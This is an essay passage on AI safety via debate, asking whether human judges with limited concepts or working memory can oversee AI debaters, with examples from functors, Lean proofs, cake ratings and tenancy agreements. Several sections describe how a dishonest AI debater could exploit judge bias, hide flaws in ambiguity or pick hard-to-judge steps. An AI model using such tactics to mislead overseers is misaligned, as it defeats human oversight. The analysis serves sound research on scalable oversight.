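People can fail to come up with a theory, fail to understand it when someone shows it to them, or understand it and still find it baffling. Only a failure to understand is directly a problem for a judge.

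The debaters make the discoveries, so judges do not need to. Hardly anyone could have come up with general relativity, but physics students learn it every year. This weakens a common argument for closure, that centuries of effort have failed to explain consciousness. That failure, which McGinn himself calls "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", is mainly evidence about how hard the explanation is to find.

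A judge doesn't need to find the theory satisfying, either. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing what they call representational closure, where people cannot produce a true theory of something, with psychological closure, where they cannot grasp the theory intuitively even if they have it. McGinn wants to establish representational closure, but much of his evidence is about how it feels to think about the brain and consciousness, such as a sense of deep confusion.

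Boudry and colleagues use the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. Sliding a square in a new direction produces a cube, which has the square's 4 corners in both their old and new positions, making 8. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract and doubles the corners again, to 16. The tesseract's edges are the cube's 12 edges in their old positions, the same 12 in their new positions, and the 8 lines that the cube's corners trace, making 32. A judge who can do this could settle a dispute about a tesseract's edges without being able to picture the shape.

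Quantum mechanics is a similar case on a larger scale. Physicists use it to make very accurate predictions, although Richard Feynman, one of its leading experts, said that nobody understands it. Intuition can also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts can often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation.

McGinn considered and rejected the possibility that people might have the right explanation of consciousness and still feel mystified. He thought that if God revealed P to us, we would stop being puzzled. So his thesis is that people cannot form the concept, not that they would dislike the explanation. That answers part of Vlerick and Boudry's charge, but he still relies heavily on bafflement as evidence.

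An unsatisfying theory can indirectly cause trouble for a judge, because a judge who goes by what sounds plausible will tend to reject a true answer that sounds absurd. A dishonest debater can exploit this tendency. Training can help, as when physics students learn to trust a calculation over their intuitions.

Very little of the evidence on either side concerns people failing to understand a theory when someone explains it to them. Boudry and colleagues think it possible that one day nobody will be able to understand some scientific theories. If people lacked only an intuitive feel for such a theory, a judge could still apply it to new cases. But if people could use the theory only by running it on a computer and reading off the results, a judge could not tell from the theory itself whether a debater had applied it correctly. Science could still continue, because the predictions could be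 right.

### Options that fit no human concept

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer applies the worry to AI systems far more intelligent than people. He expects such a system to have options that no human could have thought of and that human concepts would fit awkwardly at best. He points out that nobody can give a direct example, because any option a human could describe would be one that a human had thought of.

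This makes the lack of examples weak evidence against premise (1), since we would have none to cite even if the premise were true. It also means nobody can establish the premise by giving an example. McGinn comes closest, but he can only describe P by its role, as whatever explains consciousness.

Conitzer therefore uses an analogy in which ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests. He tells the story in several versions, as the memoirs of those humans. In one version, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies, and then kill them. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, even afterwards. In another version, the humans may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They may lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they may not develop a drug against the fungus that is killing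 the ants, and many colonies collapse.

In the version closest to debate, the humans may only pass on information. With some effort they can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease. Two humans debating the cause of the deaths in front of an ant would face the same obstacle, unless they could turn the dispute into one about something ants can recognise.

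The analogy assumes that an advanced AI system would be to us what we are to ants. Ants have no mathematics and nothing like human language, so the step from ants to people has the same weakness as the step from rats to people. Conitzer considers the reply that language, culture and some help from AI might keep extending human understanding. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the highest level possible. But he says the reply requires that nothing significant lies beyond what people can learn to understand, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions, as possible evidence of a limit, that physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. This suggests that people may never find the theory satisfying, but physicists already understand it well enough to tell a correct calculation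 from an incorrect one.

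## Judging a claim without understanding it

According to premise (2), a judge who does not understand a concept cannot tell which debater is honest about claims that use it. Unlike a physicist checking a calculation in quantum mechanics, this judge does not know what the symbols stand for. Irving and colleagues gave a mathematical counterexample to this premise when they proposed debate.

### A dispute about functors

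Alice and Bob are arguing about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge does not know what most of the words in the lemma mean, so the debaters have to keep narrowing the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine that it comes down to something like this:

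1. The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. The forgetful functor is unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. Therefore the free functor is unique.

Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth. The judge can see that she is wrong because the argument has the same form as one about a village: the May Queen is the eldest daughter of a mayor, there is only one mayor, and nobody has more than one eldest daughter, so there is only one May Queen. Bob wins, although the judge still does not know what a functor is. Premise (2) is therefore false as a claim about every concept.

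The judge has learned only that the fourth statement follows from the other three. She accepts those three because both debaters do, and because Alice would have attacked any of them if she could. If both debaters are wrong about left adjoints, the judge can reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

Alice's opening claim prevents her from switching to a new objection after she loses on the fourth statement. By saying that Lemma 23.8 is the *first* mistake, she accepted everything before it, so she would contradict herself if she now blamed Theorem 14.2 or some earlier definition. The judge can see the contradiction from the numbering alone. If she were allowed to switch, she would never run out of objections in a proof this long. Having to name the first mistake does not disadvantage an honest critic as long as she can find it, since every faulty proof has one.

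Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and whether a debater could hide a flaw that the opponent misses.

Their example shows how that could happen. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique when any two candidates are interchangeable in a precise sense, even if they are not identical. Two mathematicians can construct the free functor from different symbols, so there is more than one in the everyday sense. A judge who took "unique" in that sense would accept a false conclusion. She could probably follow an opponent's explanation of the ambiguity but would be unlikely to notice it herself.

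Not knowing the terms in a claim might even help a judge avoid belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. Irving and colleagues worry about this bias, but a judge who has never heard of functors is unlikely to have beliefs about them.

### Rubbed balloons

Hobbhahn's judge from 1800 does have beliefs about what is possible, and they count against anyone who claims to have played Fortnite. Rohin Shah replied that she could judge the debate without coming to understand electricity. The path that the debate takes might end in the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair will repel each other slightly, which she can test. (Rubber balloons came later than 1800, but two glass rods rubbed with silk would do.)

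Suppose Alice says the game runs on electricity and Bob says electricity doesn't exist. Alice replies that without electricity, two rubbed balloons would not push each other apart, and Bob denies that they do. The judge tries it, sees the balloons move apart and rules for Alice. If Bob then says that electricity may exist but nobody could build a computer, he loses because he has changed his claim. The judge still can't explain why computers are possible, but Bob had one chance to attack the weakest part of Alice's case and chose electricity, which is some evidence that the rest was harder to attack.

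A shrewder Bob would agree that the balloons repel each other but deny that electricity is the reason. He might say that rubbing warms the balloons and the warm air pushes them apart. The first experiment cannot settle this dispute, but Alice can suggest warming two balloons by the fire without rubbing them. Each time Bob offers another explanation, Alice has to find a test that the judge can carry out and that Bob's explanation fails.

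Shah's example is a reply to premise (3), which says that claims using the concept cannot be broken down into claims the judge can settle. The statement about balloons does not mention electricity, so the judge never has to rule on a claim that uses a word she doesn't understand. The functor example challenges premise (2) more directly, because the judge does have to rule on such a claim.

Hobbhahn raised a harder case, in which both debaters know that current physics is fundamentally wrong. The dishonest debater can argue from the textbook and sound more plausible. Shah agreed that dishonesty would be the better strategy in a short debate. Hobbhahn came to accept that in a longer debate, the honest debater could first point out flaws in the textbook theory and then introduce the new physics gradually. This works only if the judge can recognise those flaws.

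### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Irving and colleagues think a judge can work with an unfamiliar concept when there is a mechanical procedure for applying it. The purest example is a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Rejecting a proof with an invalid step doesn't require understanding functors. Bob could have ended the dispute over Lemma 23.8 by proving the lemma in Lean.

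But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what people think it means. In Lean's main library, mathlib, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so Lean will confirm that 1/0 = 0. Someone who read this theorem with ordinary division in mind would believe something false. A dishonest author could also define "prime" to mean "odd" and then prove that 99 is prime. So somebody has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with the original question.

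For some theorems, a judge can easily confirm the claim without understanding the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A teenager can understand this statement, but the proof mathematicians found in the 1990s uses concepts that take years to learn. A complete Lean proof would let someone who knows none of those concepts confirm that the theorem is true. A Lean proof helps much less when the theorem's statement contains an unfamiliar concept, because the judge learns that the statement is true without knowing what it means.

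OpenAI's October 2026 release shows both the value of these checks and the work that remains. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of results from an unreleased AI model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

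Without a Lean proof, a person has to follow the written argument to check a result. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument, and it revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field and found that only one had been formally verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

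Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of their favourite problems. A Lean proof could be particularly useful to someone like this. The colleague presumably knows the problem well enough to recognise a correct formal statement of it, and could then be confident of the answer without following the argument.

A Lean proof can also save a lot of reading. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who trusts Lean and wants to know only whether the results are true can concentrate on the ten theorems and their definitions.

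A Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is correct, however. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They start with a true theorem, that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{when } x \ge -1.$$

They then give a bad proof, which factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The mistake is easy to spot at $x = 0$, where the original expression is 1 and the supposed factorisation is −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the bad proof into Lean, it produced a correct proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. A user who could not read the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

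Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down after a finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five, so the code proves a weaker estimate than the paper claims. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the main theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

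Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two different proofs. If so, people can rely on the code to learn whether the theorem is true, but not if they want to use the paper's intermediate results.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder in general than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. Mathematicians can still check a particular translation carefully. Debaters could help by pointing to the line where the code and the paper differ, provided the judge understands both well enough to compare them.

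Reading the code may not be an easy way to understand a result either. Mathematicians often break a proof into intermediate claims that make it shorter and easier to follow. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib and found that intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, but only 13% of mathlib's. Length is only a rough guide to how hard a proof is to understand, but this suggests that many of OpenAI's intermediate claims do little to organise the argument.

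### From diagnosis to injustice

Outside mathematics, a judge can often check part of an argument mechanically but not all of it. For example, doctors use a checklist called the Wells score to estimate how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A pulse above 100 adds 1.5 points, and so does surgery in the past four weeks. In one common version, a total above 4 means an embolism is likely.

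Suppose a patient has a pulse of 110 and had surgery last week. A judge with no medical training can check both facts and add up their points to get 3. But the checklist also gives 3 points if the doctor considers an embolism at least as likely as any other explanation. That would raise the total to 6, so the result depends on the one item that requires a doctor's judgment.

Debaters can break down a diagnosis by naming the alternatives and asking how well each explains the symptoms. But there may be no decisive symptom, and an opponent could make a strong case look bad by attacking one weak piece of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They say this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

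Another advantage of medicine is that doctors can often find out later who was right, such as when a scan shows the clot. A judge can therefore use the accuracy of a debater's past diagnoses as evidence, even without following the reasoning behind them.

A judge may have no mechanical procedure or later result for checking a claim that a plan is unjust. Imagine a judge in 1900 considering a fire service's plan to accept only applicants at least 5 feet 5 inches tall. She thinks discrimination means applying different rules to different people, and this rule is the same for everyone. Alice says the plan is unjust because it excludes most women but only a minority of men, and because height makes no difference to how well people do the job. Today we would call this indirect discrimination, a concept the judge does not have.

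Alice can define the term, and the judge can apply the definition by measuring people and comparing the work of shorter and taller firefighters. But Bob can accept the results and still deny that the rule is unjust. They disagree about whether a rule with these effects is wrong, and no measurement will settle that. The judge also cannot rely on the form of the argument, as she did with functors. If Alice adds the premise that every rule of this kind is unjust, her conclusion follows, but Bob will reject the premise.

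Alice could compare the height rule with cases the judge already considers unfair, such as holding an election on a day when one village cannot travel. The judge might then see the injustice for herself. But she would have learned the concept by doing so, so this method does not help with concepts she cannot learn. For those, Bob's simple reply that the rule is the same for everyone might sound better than anything Alice could say.

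One response is to deny that the judge can be wrong about such questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that some formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. On this approach, if the judge still considers the height rule fair when the debate ends, it is fair. But people who learn to recognise indirect discrimination usually think they were mistaken before, not that the rule became unjust when they changed their minds.

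### How much the judge should understand

The AI researcher Sam Bowman has proposed a more demanding standard for debate than the one in the functor example. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he said that people should rely on an AI system's answer only in cases where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct".

Bowman wants a judge to reach a confident verdict only when she has a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. If one debater argued much better but left some of her questions unanswered, she should stay at 50–50. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges do reach are correct.

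A judge who followed this rule would probably not give a verdict on the free functor. She can see that the conclusion follows, but she doesn't understand why the premises are true. Bowman's rule therefore protects her from a mistake both debaters share, but also prevents her from using what they know. He accepts this limitation, saying that his approach fails if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. Irving and colleagues intended their original proposal to reach some of those answers.

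The rule also relies on the judge to recognise when she does not fully understand something. The judge in 1900 might be confident she fully understands the height rule, because she does not know she is missing a concept. Bowman himself asks whether judges might have blind spots that training cannot remove.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes almost the opposite approach, which it calls "verifiability without transparency". A person questions a single AI model and runs checks to decide whether to accept its claim, without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it reached the answer. Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can pick a requirement at random and compare the relevant entries. If Lee speaks from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim is false, however persuasive the model's explanation was.

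A passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. The organiser would need to see 59 random checks pass to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements.

Random checks save effort when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives a third table, $C$. Freivalds' test picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and asks whether

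$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying the tables in full. If $C$ is wrong, each test detects the error at least half the time, so the chance that five independent tests all miss it is at most 1 in 32. The person running the tests does not need to know what the numbers represent or how the model found $C$.

People make mistakes even in simple arithmetic, so the analysis includes a term for human error. If $q$ is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least $c$, the chance of passing a false claim is at most

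$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

With Freivalds' test, $q$ is 0.5. If the person is right 90% of the time, $\bar{q}$ is 0.55, and the chance that a false claim passes five checks rises from about 3% to about 5%. The effect on true claims is larger because one failed check leads to rejection. Even if the model always responds properly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct answer is only $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

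These guarantees show that a person can sometimes verify an answer without understanding how anyone could have found it. The accompanying simulations used a second AI model in place of the human, so they do not show how well people would do in practice. The answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

The guarantees also apply only to claims with a definite truth value that an algorithm could determine. Someone also has to supply $q$ for each kind of check. Mathematicians can prove that $q$ is at most one half for Freivalds' test. Doctors can estimate how often a diagnostic test misses a disease by studying patients whose condition they later confirmed. To estimate how often a check passes an unjust plan, researchers would need a set of plans they already knew to be unjust. If only a new concept reveals the injustice,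 people who lack that concept cannot assemble this set.

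## Reasoning that must be held in mind all at once

According to premise (3), some claims cannot be broken down into claims the judge can settle. The most likely examples are claims whose parts are uninformative on their own, so the judge has to consider them together. Working memory is a good test of the premise because psychologists have spent decades measuring how much people can hold in mind at once.

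### How many things a person can relate in one step

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argue that people are limited by the number of variables they must relate to one another at once, a number they call relational complexity. A task's complexity is that of its hardest step, when done by the easiest method available to people.

If someone's choice of restaurant depends only on how much money they have, the relation is binary because it connects two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, but matters more when they have plenty of money, the relation is ternary. If hunger also makes them extravagant, except when they are really poor, the relation is quaternary.

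Complexity does not depend on the number of steps. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy. A single sentence such as "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" can be much harder. The reader has to work out at the same time who saw, who met and who slept, because no part of the sentence is enough to determine any of these on its own.

Halford and colleagues also discuss the puzzle "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" Five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but planning the solution is hard because a person has to relate several parts of the question before they can see how to divide it. In a debate, the debaters do the planning, and the judge only has to check the steps.

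Halford and colleagues put the human limit at roughly one quaternary relation at a time. People can work within this limit by doing the task in smaller steps, which is decomposition inside one person's head, or by treating several variables as one, which psychologists call chunking. But chunking hides the relations inside the chunk. A judge who knows only that a car averaged 60 kilometres an hour can't tell whether it went 60 kilometres in an hour or 30 in half an hour.

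### Fresh cakes and frozen cakes

The limit is hard to measure because people simplify problems without being asked. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues therefore used statistical interactions, which are difficult to divide into parts.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, then freshness and flavour have a two-way interaction. If the gap between the flavours in the strength of this preference is wider for iced cakes than for plain ones, then freshness, flavour and icing have a three-way interaction. Each further factor adds another difference between differences.

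The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. They looked at bar graphs of invented results and completed sentences describing the interactions. Every factor had two values, so each extra factor doubled the number of bars. To keep this from distorting the results, the researchers compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, which together have as many bars and about as much text.

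Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell as the problems became more complex. "I kept losing information," one participant said, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study.

That drop in confidence is encouraging for debate, because a judge who notices she has lost track can decline to give a verdict. But people may not always notice. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A judge who did this could confidently give the wrong verdict.

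The 2005 study was small, and its headline figure of four variables counts only the factors. In 1998 Halford and colleagues had also counted the outcome as a variable, so that two factors and an outcome made a ternary relation. By that count, a four-way interaction relates five variables.

Later research with other tasks supports the idea that relations are what overload people. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word. People made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of each word's place.

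How much accuracy falls as relations get harder depends on the test. One common test uses a four-by-four grid in which each of four shapes must appear once in every row and column. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* explains that the easiest problems need information from one row or column, while the hardest need several rows and columns together. In earlier work, harder relations cut accuracy on this test by 30–40%, but *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* found a drop of only 10–20% on a different test.

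Psychologists also disagree about how many items working memory can hold. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items, while a rival theory puts it at seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to find out why the estimates differ. In one task, they estimated the same average capacity whether people had a long or a brief look, after accounting for the extra chances to take things in during a longer look. More time helped people use their working memory but apparently did not increase its capacity.

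Some judges may have a higher limit than others. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gave twins three tests of relational reasoning and found that a single component accounted for 63.9% of the variation in scores. Scores on this component were fairly stable when 20 pairs of twins retook the tests (reliability 0.78). Developers could use tests like these to choose judges, but this research doesn't suggest that anyone can relate dozens of variables at once.

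### Breaking up a five-way interaction

Suppose a judge can understand an interaction between at most four factors, and Alice and Bob are debating an interaction between five. A bakery has average customer ratings for 32 kinds of cake sale. The cake can be fresh or frozen, carrot or chocolate, iced or plain, and sliced or whole, and the sale can be at a weekend or on a weekday. Alice says the first four factors interact differently at weekends than on weekdays, and Bob disagrees.

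Alice claims that the four-way interaction is 3 at weekends and 1 on weekdays. The five-way interaction is the difference between these figures, so she puts it at 2. Bob says the weekend figure is wrong. People are already unreliable with four factors, so it is safer for the judge to continue than to try to read the weekend interaction from the graph. In the table, each of Alice's figures is followed by the true figure in brackets.

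| Split | Alice must justify | First part | Second part | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five-way interaction: 2 (0) | Weekend: 3 (1) | Weekday: 1 (1) | Weekend |
| 2 | Weekend: 3 (1) | Sliced: 4 (2) | Whole: 1 (1) | Sliced |
| 3 | Sliced: 4 (2) | Iced: 6 (4) | Plain: 2 (2) | Iced |
| 4 | Iced: 6 (4) | Carrot: 10 (8) | Chocolate: 4 (4) | Carrot |
| 5 | Carrot: 10 (8) | Fresh: 72 (72) | Frozen: 62 (64) | Frozen |

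In each row, Alice's first part minus her second part gives the figure she has to justify. After five splits, the dispute is about the average rating of frozen, iced, sliced carrot cake at weekends. The judge looks at one bar, sees 64, and rules for Bob, without ever having had to relate more than three numbers at a time.

But she had to accept that subtracting one four-way interaction from the other gives the five-way interaction. No bar on the graph shows that this combining rule is correct, so Bob could accept all 32 ratings and still dispute the rule.

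He might even have a good case. Suppose freshness raises sales of chocolate cake from 10 to 20 and sales of carrot cake from 30 to 60. Freshness and flavour interact if we subtract, because the increases are 10 and 30. But if we divide, there is no interaction, since freshness doubles sales of both cakes. Both calculations are correct, and the judge has to decide which one answers the question.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret interactions. *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized* contrasts the traditional method, which looks at differences between differences, with one that first removes each factor's separate effect and interprets what is left. The second method can produce nonsensical conclusions, and the choice of method depends partly on the variables and the relevant theories. Choosing a method may therefore require subject knowledge that the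 judge does not have.

For the cake ratings, Alice can first explain the rule using only freshness and flavour, which the judge can consider together. She can then add icing and show that the next step is another subtraction. Every further factor works the same way, so a judge who understands the first two steps has a good reason to accept the rest. Premise (3) is therefore false for this question, even though the judge cannot consider the whole pattern at once.

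The same is true of some questions in which every part matters. One example is whether the number of switches turned on, out of a million, is odd. Flipping any one switch changes the answer, and someone who knows the position of all but one has learned nothing about the answer. The question still divides easily, because the total is odd exactly when one half has an odd number turned on and the other half has an even number. The debaters can keep halving it, as they did with the count of primes, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single switch.

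### When nobody knows how the parts combine

Judging whether a 60-clause tenancy agreement is fair to the tenant requires considering the clauses together. Suppose one clause lets the landlord raise the rent with a month's notice, another requires the tenant to give six months' notice before leaving, and a third lets the landlord keep the deposit if the tenant leaves early. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they leave the tenant no cheap way to escape a rent increase.

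Debate works well when a few clauses settle the question. There are 34,220 ways to choose three clauses from 60, but Alice only has to find one bad combination. If she puts those clauses side by side, the judge can see the problem.

It works less well if Bob replies that the low rent and generous repair terms make up for the trap, because the answer then depends on the balance of the whole agreement. Splitting the text in half does not help. The second half can make up for an unfair first half, and two halves that each look fair can be unfair together, as when the notice periods are in different halves.

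Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not give the right result in general. If Bob scores each clause and adds up the scores, Alice can object that the scores depend on each other, because a six-month notice period deserves a different score when the rent is fixed. If Bob changes a score to allow for one other clause, she can name a third that also affects it.

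This does not prove premise (3). Lawyers have limited working memory too, and they still judge long agreements. They read one clause at a time, and experience lets them recognise familiar combinations as a single chunk. They may follow a combining rule that nobody has written down, or they may simplify and so sometimes get the answer wrong.

A rule in a lawyer's head is still of little use to a judge who isn't a lawyer. Alice can tell her that three clauses form "a standard tenant trap", but the judge can't see whether this chunk leaves out a fourth clause that makes the others harmless. If there is one, Bob can point to it. If he and Alice weigh the same clauses differently, he has nothing as definite to point to.

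### A judge who can follow three statements

The judge who can understand only three consecutive statements in a debate of 100 faces a version of the same problem. Each step may be easy to check, but she never sees the whole argument.

She could still judge the debate about cakes. For any row of the table, she needs only Alice's claim, the two parts and Bob's choice. She checks the subtraction and moves on to the part Bob chose. By the fifth row she can forget that the debate was about weekends. This works because each claim contains everything she needs for the next step.

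A judge with a narrow window would have more trouble if Alice's statement 80 contradicted her statement 4. In the dispute about functors, the judge relied on Alice's opening claim about where the first mistake was, and a judge with a narrow window would have forgotten that claim. Bob can quote the earlier statement next to the contradiction, but the judge then needs a reliable transcript to check the quotation.

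Irving and colleagues point out that judges like this can still settle any problem in PSPACE, provided that each statement's length grows only polynomially with the question's, which still allows very long statements. If Alice has to describe the entire memory of a computer with 1,000 bits, three statements could contain more than any person can keep in mind. So the theorem does not show that someone who can relate only four variables could follow the debate.

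### Judges with almost no memory

Computer scientists have studied judges with much less memory. In *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, Demirci and Say (2012) analyse a silent judge who reads an argument between a prover and a refuter.

Suppose first that the judge has a fixed amount of memory, however long the question is, and that both debaters can see everything. If the judge makes no random choices, debate can settle only the problems known as regular languages. The judge can determine whether a text contains an even number of commas, which only requires remembering "odd" or "even", but not whether a text of any length has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Debate adds nothing here, because a machine with fixed memory can solve any regular language without help.

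If the judge can also toss a fixed number of coins, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The debaters can't see the coins, so the judge can use them to choose secretly which part of a calculation to track, and a liar doesn't know where it is safe to lie. The judge may still reach the wrong verdict by chance, but *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) shows that a fixed number of coins can make the chance of error as small as one likes.

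With slightly more memory, the judge can do as well as the one in the 2018 theorem. Demirci and Say let the memory grow with the logarithm of the question's length, which is roughly enough to store a position in the text. For a million-character text, that is about 20 bits, or a small multiple of that. If such a judge must finish in polynomial time but can toss coins without a limit, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

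A proof in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) shows how a judge can work with so little memory. One debater writes out each state of a computation in order, and the other points to a place where a state does not follow from the one before it. The judge remembers three neighbouring symbols from that place and compares them with the next state.

The drawback of this construction is a longer debate. An honest prover may have to repeat the whole computation many times, because the judge has only a small chance of stopping each time it checks an alleged error. A human judge with limited time might never reach a verdict.

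These theorems assume that the debaters can play perfectly, that the judge follows its rules without error, and that the question has a precise mathematical form. Under these assumptions, a judge with a small memory can still settle hard questions. But people make mistakes, and many of the questions they care about have no precise mathematical form.

### How little of the debate a judge must read

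A judge with a poor memory might also do better by reading less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge can decide a debate after inspecting very few bits, and they give an exact limit on the number of bits for any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one.

As before, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one step, which here is a single gate. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If the circuit has $s$ gates, the number of bits she reads is at most

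$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

The judge cannot do much better than this in general. After reading a bit, she can go to one of two places next, so each bit at most doubles the number of places she might look. If the answer depends on every part of the question, she must be able to reach every part. For the million light switches, this means reading at least 20 bits. If she chooses at random what to read and has to be right at least two-thirds of the time, she could read at most three fewer bits.

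The judge ends by checking a single gate, which relates two inputs to an output. This ternary relation is well within the limit that Halford and colleagues proposed. In theory, then, limited working memory does not prevent a judge from settling any question for which someone can supply a suitable circuit.

The debaters do the rest of the work, since Alice has to write down a billion values and Bob has to find a mistake among them. The proof assumes that they have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows how the circuit is built. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters' power is limited or when they cannot see how the judge works. Both conditions would apply to debates judged by a person.

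The judge must also accept that the circuit answers the question, as subtraction did for the cakes. Nobody has a circuit that calculates whether a tenancy agreement is fair.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) partly relaxes this requirement. It replaces the circuit with a plan in ordinary language that can include questions for a person, and the debaters divide the plan into single steps. For the tenancy agreement, the plan might contain a question about each clause and instructions for combining the answers. But someone still has to write the plan, and if nobody can say how the answers combine, the only question left for the person is whether the whole agreement is fair.

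### People who see one step at a time

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only a small part of it. The experiments in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) used short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and decided whether the step was valid.

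The participants caught some of the bad arguments, because the case for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Ought later focused on Elicit, an AI research assistant that divides tasks such as reviewing scientific papers into smaller ones.

Disagreement about single steps matters more as an argument gets longer. If people correctly accept a valid step 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a valid argument of ten steps has about a 60% chance of passing every check. For 100 steps, the chance is less than 1%.

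Debate avoids most of this problem because the judge rules only on the step that the debaters dispute. An average accuracy of 95% could still be misleading because a dishonest debater can choose which step to dispute. Bob will look for the valid step that people are most likely to reject, and a long argument gives him more steps to choose from.

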